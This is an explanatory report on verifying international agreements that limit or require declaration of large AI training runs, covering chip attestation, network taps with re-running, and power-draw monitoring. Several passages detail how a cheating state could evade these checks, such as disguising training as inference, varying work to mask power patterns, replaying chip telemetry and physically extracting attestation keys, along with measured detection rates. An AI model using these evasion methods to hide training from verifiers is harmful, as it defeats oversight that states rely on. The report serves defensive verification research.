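# Combining Independent Evidence to Verify Compliance with AI Agreements

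## What has to be verified, and what counts as verifying it

Verifying an international agreement means checking whether each party is doing what it promised. States have long done this for nuclear weapons agreements. For artificial intelligence, verification would mostly concern training, the computation that turns data into a working model. The largest training runs use thousands of specialized chips for months, and several researchers have proposed that states limit such runs or announce them to one another. A state that accepted such a rule would give up something valuable, and it would want to know that its rival had done the same.

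Nobody outside a data center sees a training run. Outsiders see only traces, such as the building's power draw, its waste heat, the shipping record of a batch of chips, a signed message from a chip, or a report from an engineer. Most traces have more than one possible explanation. A warm building full of chips may be training a forbidden model, or it may be answering customers' questions. The *verifier*, the state or body that checks the agreement, has to use such traces to reach one judgment about the *inspected party*, the state whose compliance is in question together with the companies on its territory. Often the verifier has to judge whether something did not happen, the problem named in the title of Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy. Each continuing source of traces is an *evidence stream*. No single stream is conclusive, so the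 verifier has to combine several, and the value of combining them depends on whether one failure, or one clever fake, could compromise them all.

### An example agreement

Suppose two states sign an agreement whose main rule is that each must declare in advance every training run that will use more than a set amount of computation. Any undeclared run above that amount is a violation. To make the rule checkable, each state also reports its large data centers, which then become *declared sites*.

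The rule lets a state train a model of any size, provided it announces the run first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter rule, under which a group of states led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs. The verifier's task is nearly the same under either rule, because it has to find large runs that somebody wants to hide.

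The amount of computation in a run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs:

operations = chips × operations per chip per second × share of capacity in use × seconds

Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of capacity, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Twice as many chips would perform the same number in 45 days. A verifier who knows only how many chips a state owns can therefore estimate the most it could have computed, but not what it did compute.

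### Why count computation

Training also needs data, algorithms, skilled people and electricity, and a verifier could in principle track any of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, compares resources by how narrowly they serve large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up. A specialized resource lets the verifier leave unrelated businesses alone, and a bulky one is hard to hide. High-end AI chips are fairly specialized and fairly bulky. Algorithms are about as specialized as chips but take up almost no space. Datasets also take up almost no space, and smaller projects use them too. Electricity is bulky but has many uses besides AI. Water is an even worse candidate, because some data centers evaporate roughly 1,800 to 2,900 liters per megawatt-hour for cooling while others use chillers and need none.

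A computation threshold cannot be set very low. Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 high-end gaming cards match 33 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips, so a rule that covered tens of AI chips would require the verifier to monitor gamers. A fixed threshold also permits more capable AI over time, because chips get faster and algorithms get more out of each operation. Baker and colleagues think that blocking a given capability indefinitely this way is probably unworkable, and they see verification as a way to monitor the frontier while defenses catch up. Even verifying perfect compliance would show only that the parties kept the rule, not whether the rule makes anyone safer.

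### Four ways to cheat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, distinguishes between correct declarations and complete ones. Baker and colleagues start from this distinction and ask whether the declared uses of large-scale computation comply with the rules, and whether there are any undeclared uses. This gives the verifier four subgoals: to check that declarations are true, that the declared uses are allowed, that no undeclared computation takes place in data centers the verifier knows about, and that none takes place in data centers it doesn't know about. The corresponding ways to cheat, with some adjustment to fit the example agreement, are the four *cheating routes*.

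The simplest violation is a *false report*. For example, a state tells the verifier that it will use a cluster of chips to serve customers in the spring, but trains a model on it instead.

A state can also put *a forbidden run inside a declared one*. It declares a training run and carries it out, but overstates how much computation the run needs and uses the surplus to train a second model. The example departs here from Baker and colleagues, whose corresponding subgoal concerns honest declarations of prohibited things, such as training data that contain banned biological sequences. An agreement that requires only declarations contains hardly any such prohibitions. Under their scheme, the overstated declaration would arguably count as inaccurate. This example treats it as a separate route because the chips, dates and totals all match the declaration, so the verifier can detect the second model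 only by examining the content of the work.

*Secret use of a known site* means leaving chip time out of the declarations, for instance by reporting running machines as idle. A *hidden site* is an unreported data center or a scattered set of chips large enough to break the agreement.

Closing these four routes is enough because any undeclared run above the threshold must use at least one of them. The run needs chips, which are either at declared sites or somewhere else. If they are somewhere else, the state has a hidden site. If they are at declared sites and the state leaves the chip time out of its declarations, it has made secret use of a known site. If the state declares the chip time under some other description, then either the declared work did not take place as described, which makes the report false, or it did and the forbidden run went on inside it. Baker and colleagues designed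 their own framework to cover every case in this way, but they add that a verifier will in practice be only fairly sure of each step, so compliance follows only with some probability. How high that probability must be is a political choice.

"Somewhere else" includes rented machines in a third country, which are a real gap in an agreement between two states. Baker and colleagues list two remedies, which are to bring the hosting states into the agreement or to use export controls and energy policy to keep the chips in cooperative states.

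The argument also has an exception, which Baker and colleagues note, because it assumes that the whole forbidden run uses one route. Let the threshold be T, and suppose a state does 0.6T of the training in unreported hours at a declared site and another 0.6T at a small hidden one. A half-trained model is a file and can be moved between the two sites without much difficulty. Checks designed to detect violations of size T would miss both parts, even though the state has completed a run of 1.2T. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, which halves the threshold for each check whenever the task is split in two. With four routes, each check would have to detect anything above T/4, since four pieces below T/4 cannot add up to T. These lower thresholds make detection harder, because many verification methods rely on sampling and approximation, and smaller violations are harder to distinguish from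 noise.

The example rule concerns only training, so the verifier has less to establish. It needs to know that the chips in question were serving users and not training, but it does not need to know what the model told those users. However, developers increasingly train models on text that other models have generated, and generating that text looks exactly like serving users. The agreement would have to state whether such computation counts toward the threshold.

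### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

*Monitoring* is collecting data, such as meter readings of a data center's power use. *Verification* is judging from the data whether a party complies, as when an analyst concludes that the readings do not fit the declared work. *Enforcement* is what other states do about a violation, such as imposing sanctions. In the nuclear field, separate bodies handle verification and enforcement. The IAEA assesses compliance and refers apparent violations to states, chiefly by reporting to the UN Security Council.

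Verification and enforcement can overlap. For example, engineers could design a chip that blocks work the agreement forbids, which would do both at once. Baker and colleagues urge caution with tools like this and suggest, as one safeguard, that several parties approve any enforcement action. A party's refusal to cooperate doesn't prove that it carried out a forbidden run, but nuclear inspectors can presume the worst from such a refusal, and an agreement can make it a violation in itself.

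### How good is a check?

Two numbers describe a check's performance. Its *detection probability* is the chance that a real violation triggers an alarm, and its *false alarm rate* is how often it raises an alarm when the party is complying.

In an invented example, a verifier compares the chip time available at a declared site each quarter with the chip time that the declared work explains, and raises an alarm if more than 10% is unexplained. Before the agreement takes effect, engineers from both states test the check. They secretly divert chips to an undeclared run in 100 trials and operate honestly in another 100. The check raises an alarm in 80 of the dishonest trials and in 5 of the honest ones, perhaps because a meter drifted or a job crashed, so the detection probability is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If the engineers lower the threshold from 10% to 5%, they might catch 92 of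 the diversions but wrongly flag 20 of the honest trials. Changing the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other, and only better evidence improves both.

A 5% false-alarm rate across 40 honest sites produces an average of two false alarms a quarter, or eight a year, and each could look to the other side like an attempt to cheat. The 80% detection rate also somewhat overstates how well the check works, because the engineers staged only the diversions they could think of. Baker and colleagues set a harder standard, the probability of catching a highly motivated major government, and of catching it quickly, since an alarm is much less useful after the model is finished.

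The four routes to cheating also have to be assessed together, because a state can choose whichever is least likely to be detected. Suppose the verifier would catch a false report with probability 90%, a padded declaration with 80%, secret use of a known site with 85% and a hidden site with 30%. A state that wants to avoid getting caught builds the hidden site, so the whole system has only about a 30% chance of catching it, and raising the 90% to 99% would not help. Baker and colleagues make this point on the condition that the routes do not differ much in cost, but they often will. A secret data center for thousands of chips is a major construction project, whereas padding a declaration takes some paperwork and a few discreet engineers, so a government might well accept the greater risk of exposure. The route with the lowest detection probability is therefore only a good first guess at where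 cheating would occur.

### The position in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to anything like the example. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue to meet in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Xinhua reported the same two points from the Chinese side in *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

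When the leaders met again in Shenzhen later that month, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no means of checking this. None of these understandings requires either state to declare a training run or let the other check its data centers, and each government chooses what to send through an incident channel.

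Interest in verification has grown. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's newsletter article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Research on verification goes back to at least 2024, when *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues) listed ten methods. Baker and colleagues have since sorted the options into six "layers", from chip features to intelligence agencies.

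The technical tools are at the pilot stage at best. The UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety evaluations with the developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using chip features that let one party test another's model without seeing its contents. All the parties were willing, and catching a state that hides a run would be much harder. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computation in chip-hours. They argue that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think further measures could hold the error to about 6%. At a company with a million chips, a 6% error could conceal the work of 60,000 chips, six times the number in the 90-day run calculated above.

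*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in late November, likewise finds that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing. Baker and colleagues (2025) expected that a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research had advanced substantially. They thought that programs for insiders could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation.

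## What a chip's signed report can prove

The example agreement covers computation done on AI chips, so a trustworthy record from the chips would be the most direct evidence a verifier could get. One way to produce such a record is *attestation*, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. A verifier anywhere can check the signature. Baker and colleagues think built-in features like this could eventually leave the smallest margins of error of any method, if researchers can solve the security problems. Simple forms of attestation are already common because they help ordinary companies keep out hackers.

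### From a secret key to a signed report

Attestation begins in the factory, where the manufacturer puts a private key, a long secret number, into the chip. Software should not be able to read this key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one with the matching public key. The manufacturer also signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a chip it made.

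Each time the chip starts, it goes through *secure boot*. The first instructions, which are permanently built into the hardware, load the next piece of software only if it has an approved signature. That software checks the piece after it in the same way. If a signature is wrong, startup stops.

Secure boot keeps unapproved software out, but it gives a distant verifier nothing to look at. The chip therefore also *measures* its software. It computes a hash of each piece, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the software changes. The chip combines the hashes into a running value:

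new value = hash(old value, hash of the software just loaded)

Software can add to this value but cannot return it to an earlier state, so a program cannot erase the record of one that loaded before it.

To get a report, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip replies with that number, its identity and the running value, all signed with the private key. The verifier checks that the signature is valid, that the manufacturer certified the key and has not revoked it, and that the running value matches software on an approved list. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent, since otherwise the inspected party could resend an old report from when the chip was running approved software.

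### Keeping a record of the work

With *confidential computing*, the chip runs a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change, and attestation lets a distant user confirm that the isolation is on. Nvidia's H100 and later Blackwell chips have this feature, and cloud companies offer it to customers who do not want to trust the provider with their data. Under an AI agreement, the inspected party would own both the machines and the secrets, so the verifier would instead rely on the isolation to be sure that the owner had not altered the program that keeps the log.

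The log would be a *signed workload record*. For each job, approved software would record the start and end times, the number of operations, and hashes of the code, the data and the model, and the chip would sign the entry. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the contents, but they stop the inspected party from swapping in a different file later. In the 90-day run calculated earlier, each of the 10,000 chips performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The verifier could add up the chips' records, compare the total with the declaration, and ask about any chip that has weeks with no entries.

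Baker and colleagues list much of this as an open research problem. Even if the system software is trustworthy, researchers still need a way to establish which code a chip ran and where the model and data were, despite the owner's attempts to disguise this.

### Genuine chip, approved software, declared work

A valid attestation may provide evidence for three separate claims: that the chip is genuine, that it runs approved software, and that it did the declared work. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, so people can easily infer too much from the attestation.

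Suppose a state declares that 10,000 chips at one site will spend the spring answering customers' questions, and every chip returns a valid report. The verifier then has good evidence that the chips are genuine, provided nobody has extracted their keys. The evidence about their software is somewhat weaker, because the fingerprint covers only what each chip loaded. An attacker who finds a flaw in an approved program may be able to change what it does after loading without changing the fingerprint.

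The reports provide hardly any evidence that the chips were answering questions rather than training a model. Standard AI software can do both, so the measurements would look the same either way, and a false claim about the work would go undetected. A workload record would help, but a hash shows only that a file is the one the state declared, not what the file does. If a state padded a declared run to hide a forbidden one, it could declare the padded program from the start, and every hash would match. The parties could agree on software that examines the program for them.

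### Checking where a chip is

An ordinary attestation does not show where the chip is, and network addresses are easy to disguise. Signal delay is harder to fake. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server at a known place sends a chip a random number and times the signed reply, then

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

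A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply proves very little, since the chip might be far away or just badly connected. Timing replies to several servers in different places narrows the area. Cables take detours and signing takes time, so the method can often show which region a chip is in, but not which building. The method also depends on the key staying secret, because a machine near the server with a copy of the key could pass the test in the chip's place.

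Interest in location checks has come mostly from US export controls, which are meant to keep advanced chips out of China. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore such checks. At the end of that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In December, Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software, which uses the chips' confidential-computing features and the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers.

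Customers choose whether to install Nvidia's software, so it can help an honest company track its machines, but a state that wants to hide chips won't install it. The H20 dispute suggests how China might react to a treaty that relied on chips reporting their location to an American company. A joint system would need servers that both states had checked.

### When the verifier cannot trust the chip

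Everything so far assumes that the manufacturer built the chip honestly and that the private key is still secret. Neither assumption is safe between rival states. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so China would have to trust keys that an American company had installed, and the United States would have to trust the keys in Chinese chips.

Inspecting a chip may not show whether its reports can be trusted. Researchers have shown that someone in the supply chain can alter a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. He also says that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust,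 and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. He recommends giving very low priority to mutually trusted AI chips. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful in the long run and propose research on scanning a chip's layout and comparing it with the published design. Cankaya's view seems more realistic for chips already in data centers, since Baker and colleagues themselves say that insecure chips may have to be replaced.

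Physical tampering is a more immediate problem. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the machine. It defeated the confidential-computing protections of current Intel and AMD server processors and exposed keys used for attestation. The researchers showed that it also undermined the protection of Nvidia's AI chips, which work alongside those processors. Vendors tend to treat physical attacks as outside what their products promise to stop, and *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article by the Italian technology firm noze, notes such a limit for the H100. That limit may be acceptable to a cloud customer worried mainly about remote hackers, but under the example agreement the likely attacker owns the building and has months to work on the machines.

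A newer worry is that someone could forge the signatures chips use. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and are not publishing their methods, so the effect on attestation is unknown. If a weakness makes forgery possible, a state could produce valid-looking reports without the private keys. Replacing the affected algorithm could also be slow, because parts of secure boot are fixed in the hardware. The companies said that the findings do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, so a new agreement could reduce this risk by requiring post-quantum signatures from the start.

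### Checking the work from outside

Cankaya's alternative is to record the data that enters and leaves a group of machines and test later whether the declared work explains it. Nobody has built the full system, but he thinks existing components would be enough for most of it and a state could add it to operating data centers. He wants it to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%.

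The inspected party would divide its AI servers into units and allow data in and out of each unit only through monitored cables. A *network tap* on each cable copies the passing data. Two strands of glass fiber fused together can do the copying, and this part is simple enough for inspectors to check under a microscope. The tap computes hashes of the data and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the inspected party keeps the data. The inspected party also receives everything the tap sends and can recompute the hashes, so it would notice if the tap were leaking secrets.

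The hashes commit the inspected party to one version of events, because substituting more innocent data would produce a different hash. At any later time, the verifier can pick some of the hashes at random and demand the data behind them. If the data is missing or does not match, the party fails the check.

The data stays inside the inspected party's facility, in a sealed environment with at least three separate computers. The inspected party, the verifier and a third party each trust one of them. Each computer reruns the declared computation and compares its result with the recorded one, and no result leaves the environment unless the computers agree. A small trusted computer may have to hand the heavy arithmetic to an untrusted AI chip. If so, it sends the chip the inputs but not the recorded answer, so the chip can match the answer only by doing the arithmetic.

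#### How many records to check

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, checking a sample of 300 gives the verifier about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, that chance falls to about 26%, and the verifier needs to check about 3,000 records to get back to 95%. The total number of records barely affects these figures, so a larger data center does not require a larger sample.

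A small false share does more harm at a larger company, however. At a company with a million chips, 1% of the chip time is enough for the entire 90-day run, so a verifier there would need to rule out much smaller shares. The formula also holds only if a check always detects a false record. If a check detected a false record only half the time, 300 checks would reveal a 1% false share about 78% of the time.

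#### Why an honest re-run can fail to match

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. An honest re-run may therefore give a slightly different answer. To prevent this, Cankaya proposes that the inspected party record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. He has used these details to reproduce the exact arithmetic of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, in software that imitates the chip's rounding. He describes this as a proof of concept and has not tried to make it fast.

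Some mismatches will still have innocent causes, such as a hardware fault or a wrong log entry. Cankaya says the parties must test the system beforehand to learn what typical false alarms look like, and must agree on how to investigate a mismatch. He leaves the details of that procedure open.

#### Training is harder to check than serving users

When a model is answering users, a unit can be as small as a few hundred chips, and the taps mainly need to capture the text going in and out. Large training runs use many more chips, which constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, so the verifier would have to put the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the very fast links inside it. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) calls checking training "arguably more technically demanding" than checking inference (the use of a finished model).

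Verifying a ban on all training could rely mostly on checking inference, because the verifier would only have to confirm that the chips were doing nothing else. The example agreement allows declared training runs, so its verifier needs to check training too. Re-running samples of inference could expose a site that claims to serve customers but is training a model. Finding a second model inside a declared training run would require checks on the training itself.

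#### Work that leaves no record

Random sampling covers only what the taps recorded. A state might run a job that sends almost nothing through the monitored cables and get the results out some other way. Cankaya's design therefore includes guards, control over which devices enter the building, and measures against leaks through radio signals or power lines. He thinks holding such leaks below a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than stopping them entirely. That limit could be enough to enforce a rule about training, because sending out a one-terabyte model at one kilobit per second would take about 250 years. Short answers from a secret model, though, could be sent out in moments.

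The verifier could also look for spare capacity by filling a machine's memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it under a tight time limit. A machine that had kept some memory free for secret work would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Local memory responds in roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell two servers' memory apart from response times. Electrical measurements offer another check. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) detected disguised training from the current a chip drew.

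### What the 2026 prototypes have shown

The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so the project is a better test than a demonstration by the builders would be. Amodo's account of the two projects describes work in progress and gives no results, so it is too early to say how well taps and re-running work against a determined opponent.

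Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove cryptographically that this model produced a given reply. If such proofs became practical for large models, the verifier could do without the sealed environment and its three computers. Proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing it, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). If a company had to prove only one randomly chosen reply in 10,000, the proofs would add about 1% to its computing bill.

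Cankaya reaches a similar conclusion using an older proof system and a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. He calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, that would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the fleet's recorded inference that day was false. He expects each proof to take about ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger. These proofs cover only the replies the company reports, so they do not show that its chips did nothing else.

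### Chips that never report

All of these checks depend on the verifier already knowing about the chip or cable. If a registered chip at a declared site stops sending reports, the verifier will notice and can ask why, but it doesn't expect reports from a chip that was never registered. A state with a hidden site also has good reason to keep its declared sites in perfect order to avoid attention. The verifier would therefore expect nearly the same flawless attestations whether or not a hidden site existed, so they are almost no evidence either way. To know how many chips should be reporting, the verifier needs a count from another source, such as a registry of the chips that manufacturers have made and sold.

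## What power use and heat reveal about a data center

Chips draw electricity whether or not they report their activity, and nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Power and heat therefore give a verifier evidence that does not depend on the chips' own software. Inspectors can attach meters inside a declared site and compare the readings with the work the state has declared. Analysts can also estimate a site's size from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and perhaps find unreported sites, but meters inside the site are far more precise. Both methods measure energy, which is only a rough guide to the computation performed.

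### Compute accounting at a declared site

*Compute accounting* compares the computation a site could have done with the computation its declared work would require. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with physical sensors: counting chip-hours, calculating operations from power, and matching patterns in the power draw. All three require the verifier to confirm the declared work separately, for instance by re-running samples of it.

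One chip running for one hour is one *chip-hour*. Electricity meters on the equipment that feeds each server can show how many chips were active and for how long. The verifier then works out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the declared work.

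Suppose a declared site has 20,000 chips that were all active for 90 days, a total of 43.2 million chip-hours. The state has declared a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the verifier assumes 40% utilization. At that rate, the declared run would take about 34.7 million chip-hours, leaving 8.5 million, a fifth of the total, unexplained. Those hours would be enough for a second run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. But if utilization was only 33%, the declared run took about 42.1 million chip-hours, and less than 3% of the total is unexplained.

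The meter reading is the same in both cases. If the verifier raises an alarm whenever more than 10% of the chip time is unexplained, as in the earlier hypothetical test, the result changes at a utilization of about 36%. A disagreement of a few percentage points over utilization, which depends on how well engineers tuned their software, would therefore determine whether the verifier raises an alarm.

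Utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Baker and colleagues want the verifier to assume a high value, because a state that ran its declared work more efficiently than assumed could use the saved chip time for something else. But under a high assumption, honest states with less skilled engineers could not account for all their chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar clusters have achieved in practice, and helping the inspected party to reach it. They acknowledge that such help would be technology transfer, which could be hard to win political support for in either country.

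### From watts to operations

The verifier could also try to calculate the operations directly from the power draw:

operations between times a and b = ∫ₐᵇ P(t) × e(t) dt

Here P(t) is the power in watts at time t, and e(t) is the chips' efficiency in operations per joule. If the 20,000 chips draw 700 watts each, they use about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ joules in 90 days. At 4.6 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, that energy is enough for about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the declared amount. At twice the efficiency, the same energy is enough for about 10²⁶ operations.

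A good meter accurately measures power draw, P(t), but not efficiency, e(t). Efficiency depends on the chip's voltage and temperature, the precision of the numbers it handles, and how far data travels from memory. It also depends on the values of those numbers, since multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these effects on Nvidia's A100, an older data-center chip. The most energy-intensive operations they tested used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Within one 16-bit number format, the energy per operation still varied by a factor of two, mostly because of the values being multiplied.

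Training software often recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, so the chip performs more operations than the model strictly needs. The verifier would have to limit how much recomputation the state can claim.

A cheating state can exploit all this uncertainty. It runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, lets the verifier believe the work was expensive, and spends the difference on a hidden job. The largest job the energy total can hide is

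(declared operations × uncertainty in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden job must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues combined the two limits and expressed the result as a share of what the chip could do at full speed over the whole period. The share depends heavily on what else the verifier knows. Each row of the table assumes the verifier also knows everything in the rows above it.

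| What the verifier knows besides the power draw | Hidden work it cannot exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work takes, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| That hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two tested pieces of a real language model | 0.071 |
| That the chip was warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

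The top figure exceeds 1 because the hidden job can use a faster, less precise number format. This worst case may be impossible to reach, and its lowest-energy operations multiply zeros, which trains nothing. If the hidden job has to use the 16-bit format typical of serious training, the figure falls to 0.66. Hidden work is still a real danger, since Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one with no hidden work and one with hidden work of up to 0.41 of capacity.

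The lower rows are hard to reach in practice because re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the state ran it, and no deployable method can establish that today. Without the clock speed, the figure stays at about 1. The measurements also come from single A100s, and there is no version yet for a whole facility. If the shares did carry over to a whole facility, the state could hide about 9 × 10²⁴ of the roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations that the 20,000-chip site could perform in 90 days, even under the strictest conditions. At a share of 0.41, it could hide more operations than the entire declared run used.

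### Telling training from inference

The pattern of power draw over time carries information that the total does not. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results, and repeat this cycle roughly once a second. Requests from users arrive irregularly, so inference has no such shared cycle. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier measurements from cloud data centers in which the synchronized peaks of training came within about 3% of the rated power, while inference stayed about 21% below it.

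*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested how well an outside observer can use such differences. The researchers clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model.

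They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having seen them before. The fourth scatters small updates to an add-on for the model among long stretches of inference, and the classifier caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The fourth also changes only a small fraction of the model, so it suits adapting a finished model better than training a large one from scratch. The example agreement covers training from scratch.

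Chips have their own power and temperature sensors, which are cheaper to use than an external probe. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine built-in measurements once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. They identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when training was disguised in the ways that were hardest to detect. Their method assumes that nobody can falsify the readings. A state that controls the software could replay readings from an innocent job, so the method has the same problems as attestation. An external probe avoids these problems, but somebody has to install and guard it.

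Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they might miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson instead recorded the current of an H200 doing only permitted work, either answering requests or sitting idle, and had a program flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 bursts of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used a tiny model on one chip. At that false-alarm rate, a site that monitored each of 20,000 chips separately would get more than 2,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would need to look for deviations shared by many chips.

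The recording of permitted work is the weak point. If the state secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the program will treat training as normal and raise no alarm later. In one of Kimpson's tests, mixing 90 seconds of training into about half an hour of the recordings that set the alarm level completely hid one kind of disguised run. Leaving some permitted work out of all the recordings does less harm, because honest work then sets off constant alarms and the verifier notices the problem.

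#### One meter for the whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies whether a single meter on a facility's power supply could detect the regular rise and fall in power caused by a large training run. The frequency of this pattern drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the paper uses a method from sonar for tracking a tone as its pitch changes. The program cuts the power record into 16-second pieces, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece, and finds the best slowly changing path of frequencies across them. It needs at least two power readings a second.

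In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight ways to hide the beat, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but only 13% of such runs escaped detection over a full day, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In an experiment with a small model, the disguise also required 93% more computation to reach the same quality.

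These detection rates come from simulated power data. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but the researchers have not checked the inference part against real ones. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also flatten the beat, and a data center might install them for an innocent reason, since power companies dislike rapid swings in demand. The verifier would then have to put a meter between the batteries and the chips. Some innocent work also has a beat, including large batches of inference that repeat the same steps.

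For the example agreement, pattern matching works best against a false report or secret use of a known site, where the state claims that its chips are idle or serving customers. It helps much less against a forbidden run inside a declared one, because the verifier expects to see training there. To separate two runs behind one meter, the verifier would need the energy total, which is weak evidence about amounts. Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as they become more technically alike, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

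### Audited compute disclosures

The chip-hour calculation used an assumed utilization because the verifier knew only the size of the declared run. A company's own job records would show how many hours the run actually took. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would list every job with its owner, chip type, time window, code and data. The company would convert all its chip time into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In an invented example of such a disclosure, 64% of the computation goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% goes to customers, and 7% is idle.

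The 6% error they hope to reach with further measures is an estimate based on argument, and it is meant to hold even when a company is under strong pressure to cheat. At the example site, a 6% error in total chip time would be 2.6 million chip-hours, enough for a run of nearly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than a third of the amount left unexplained under the 40% assumption.

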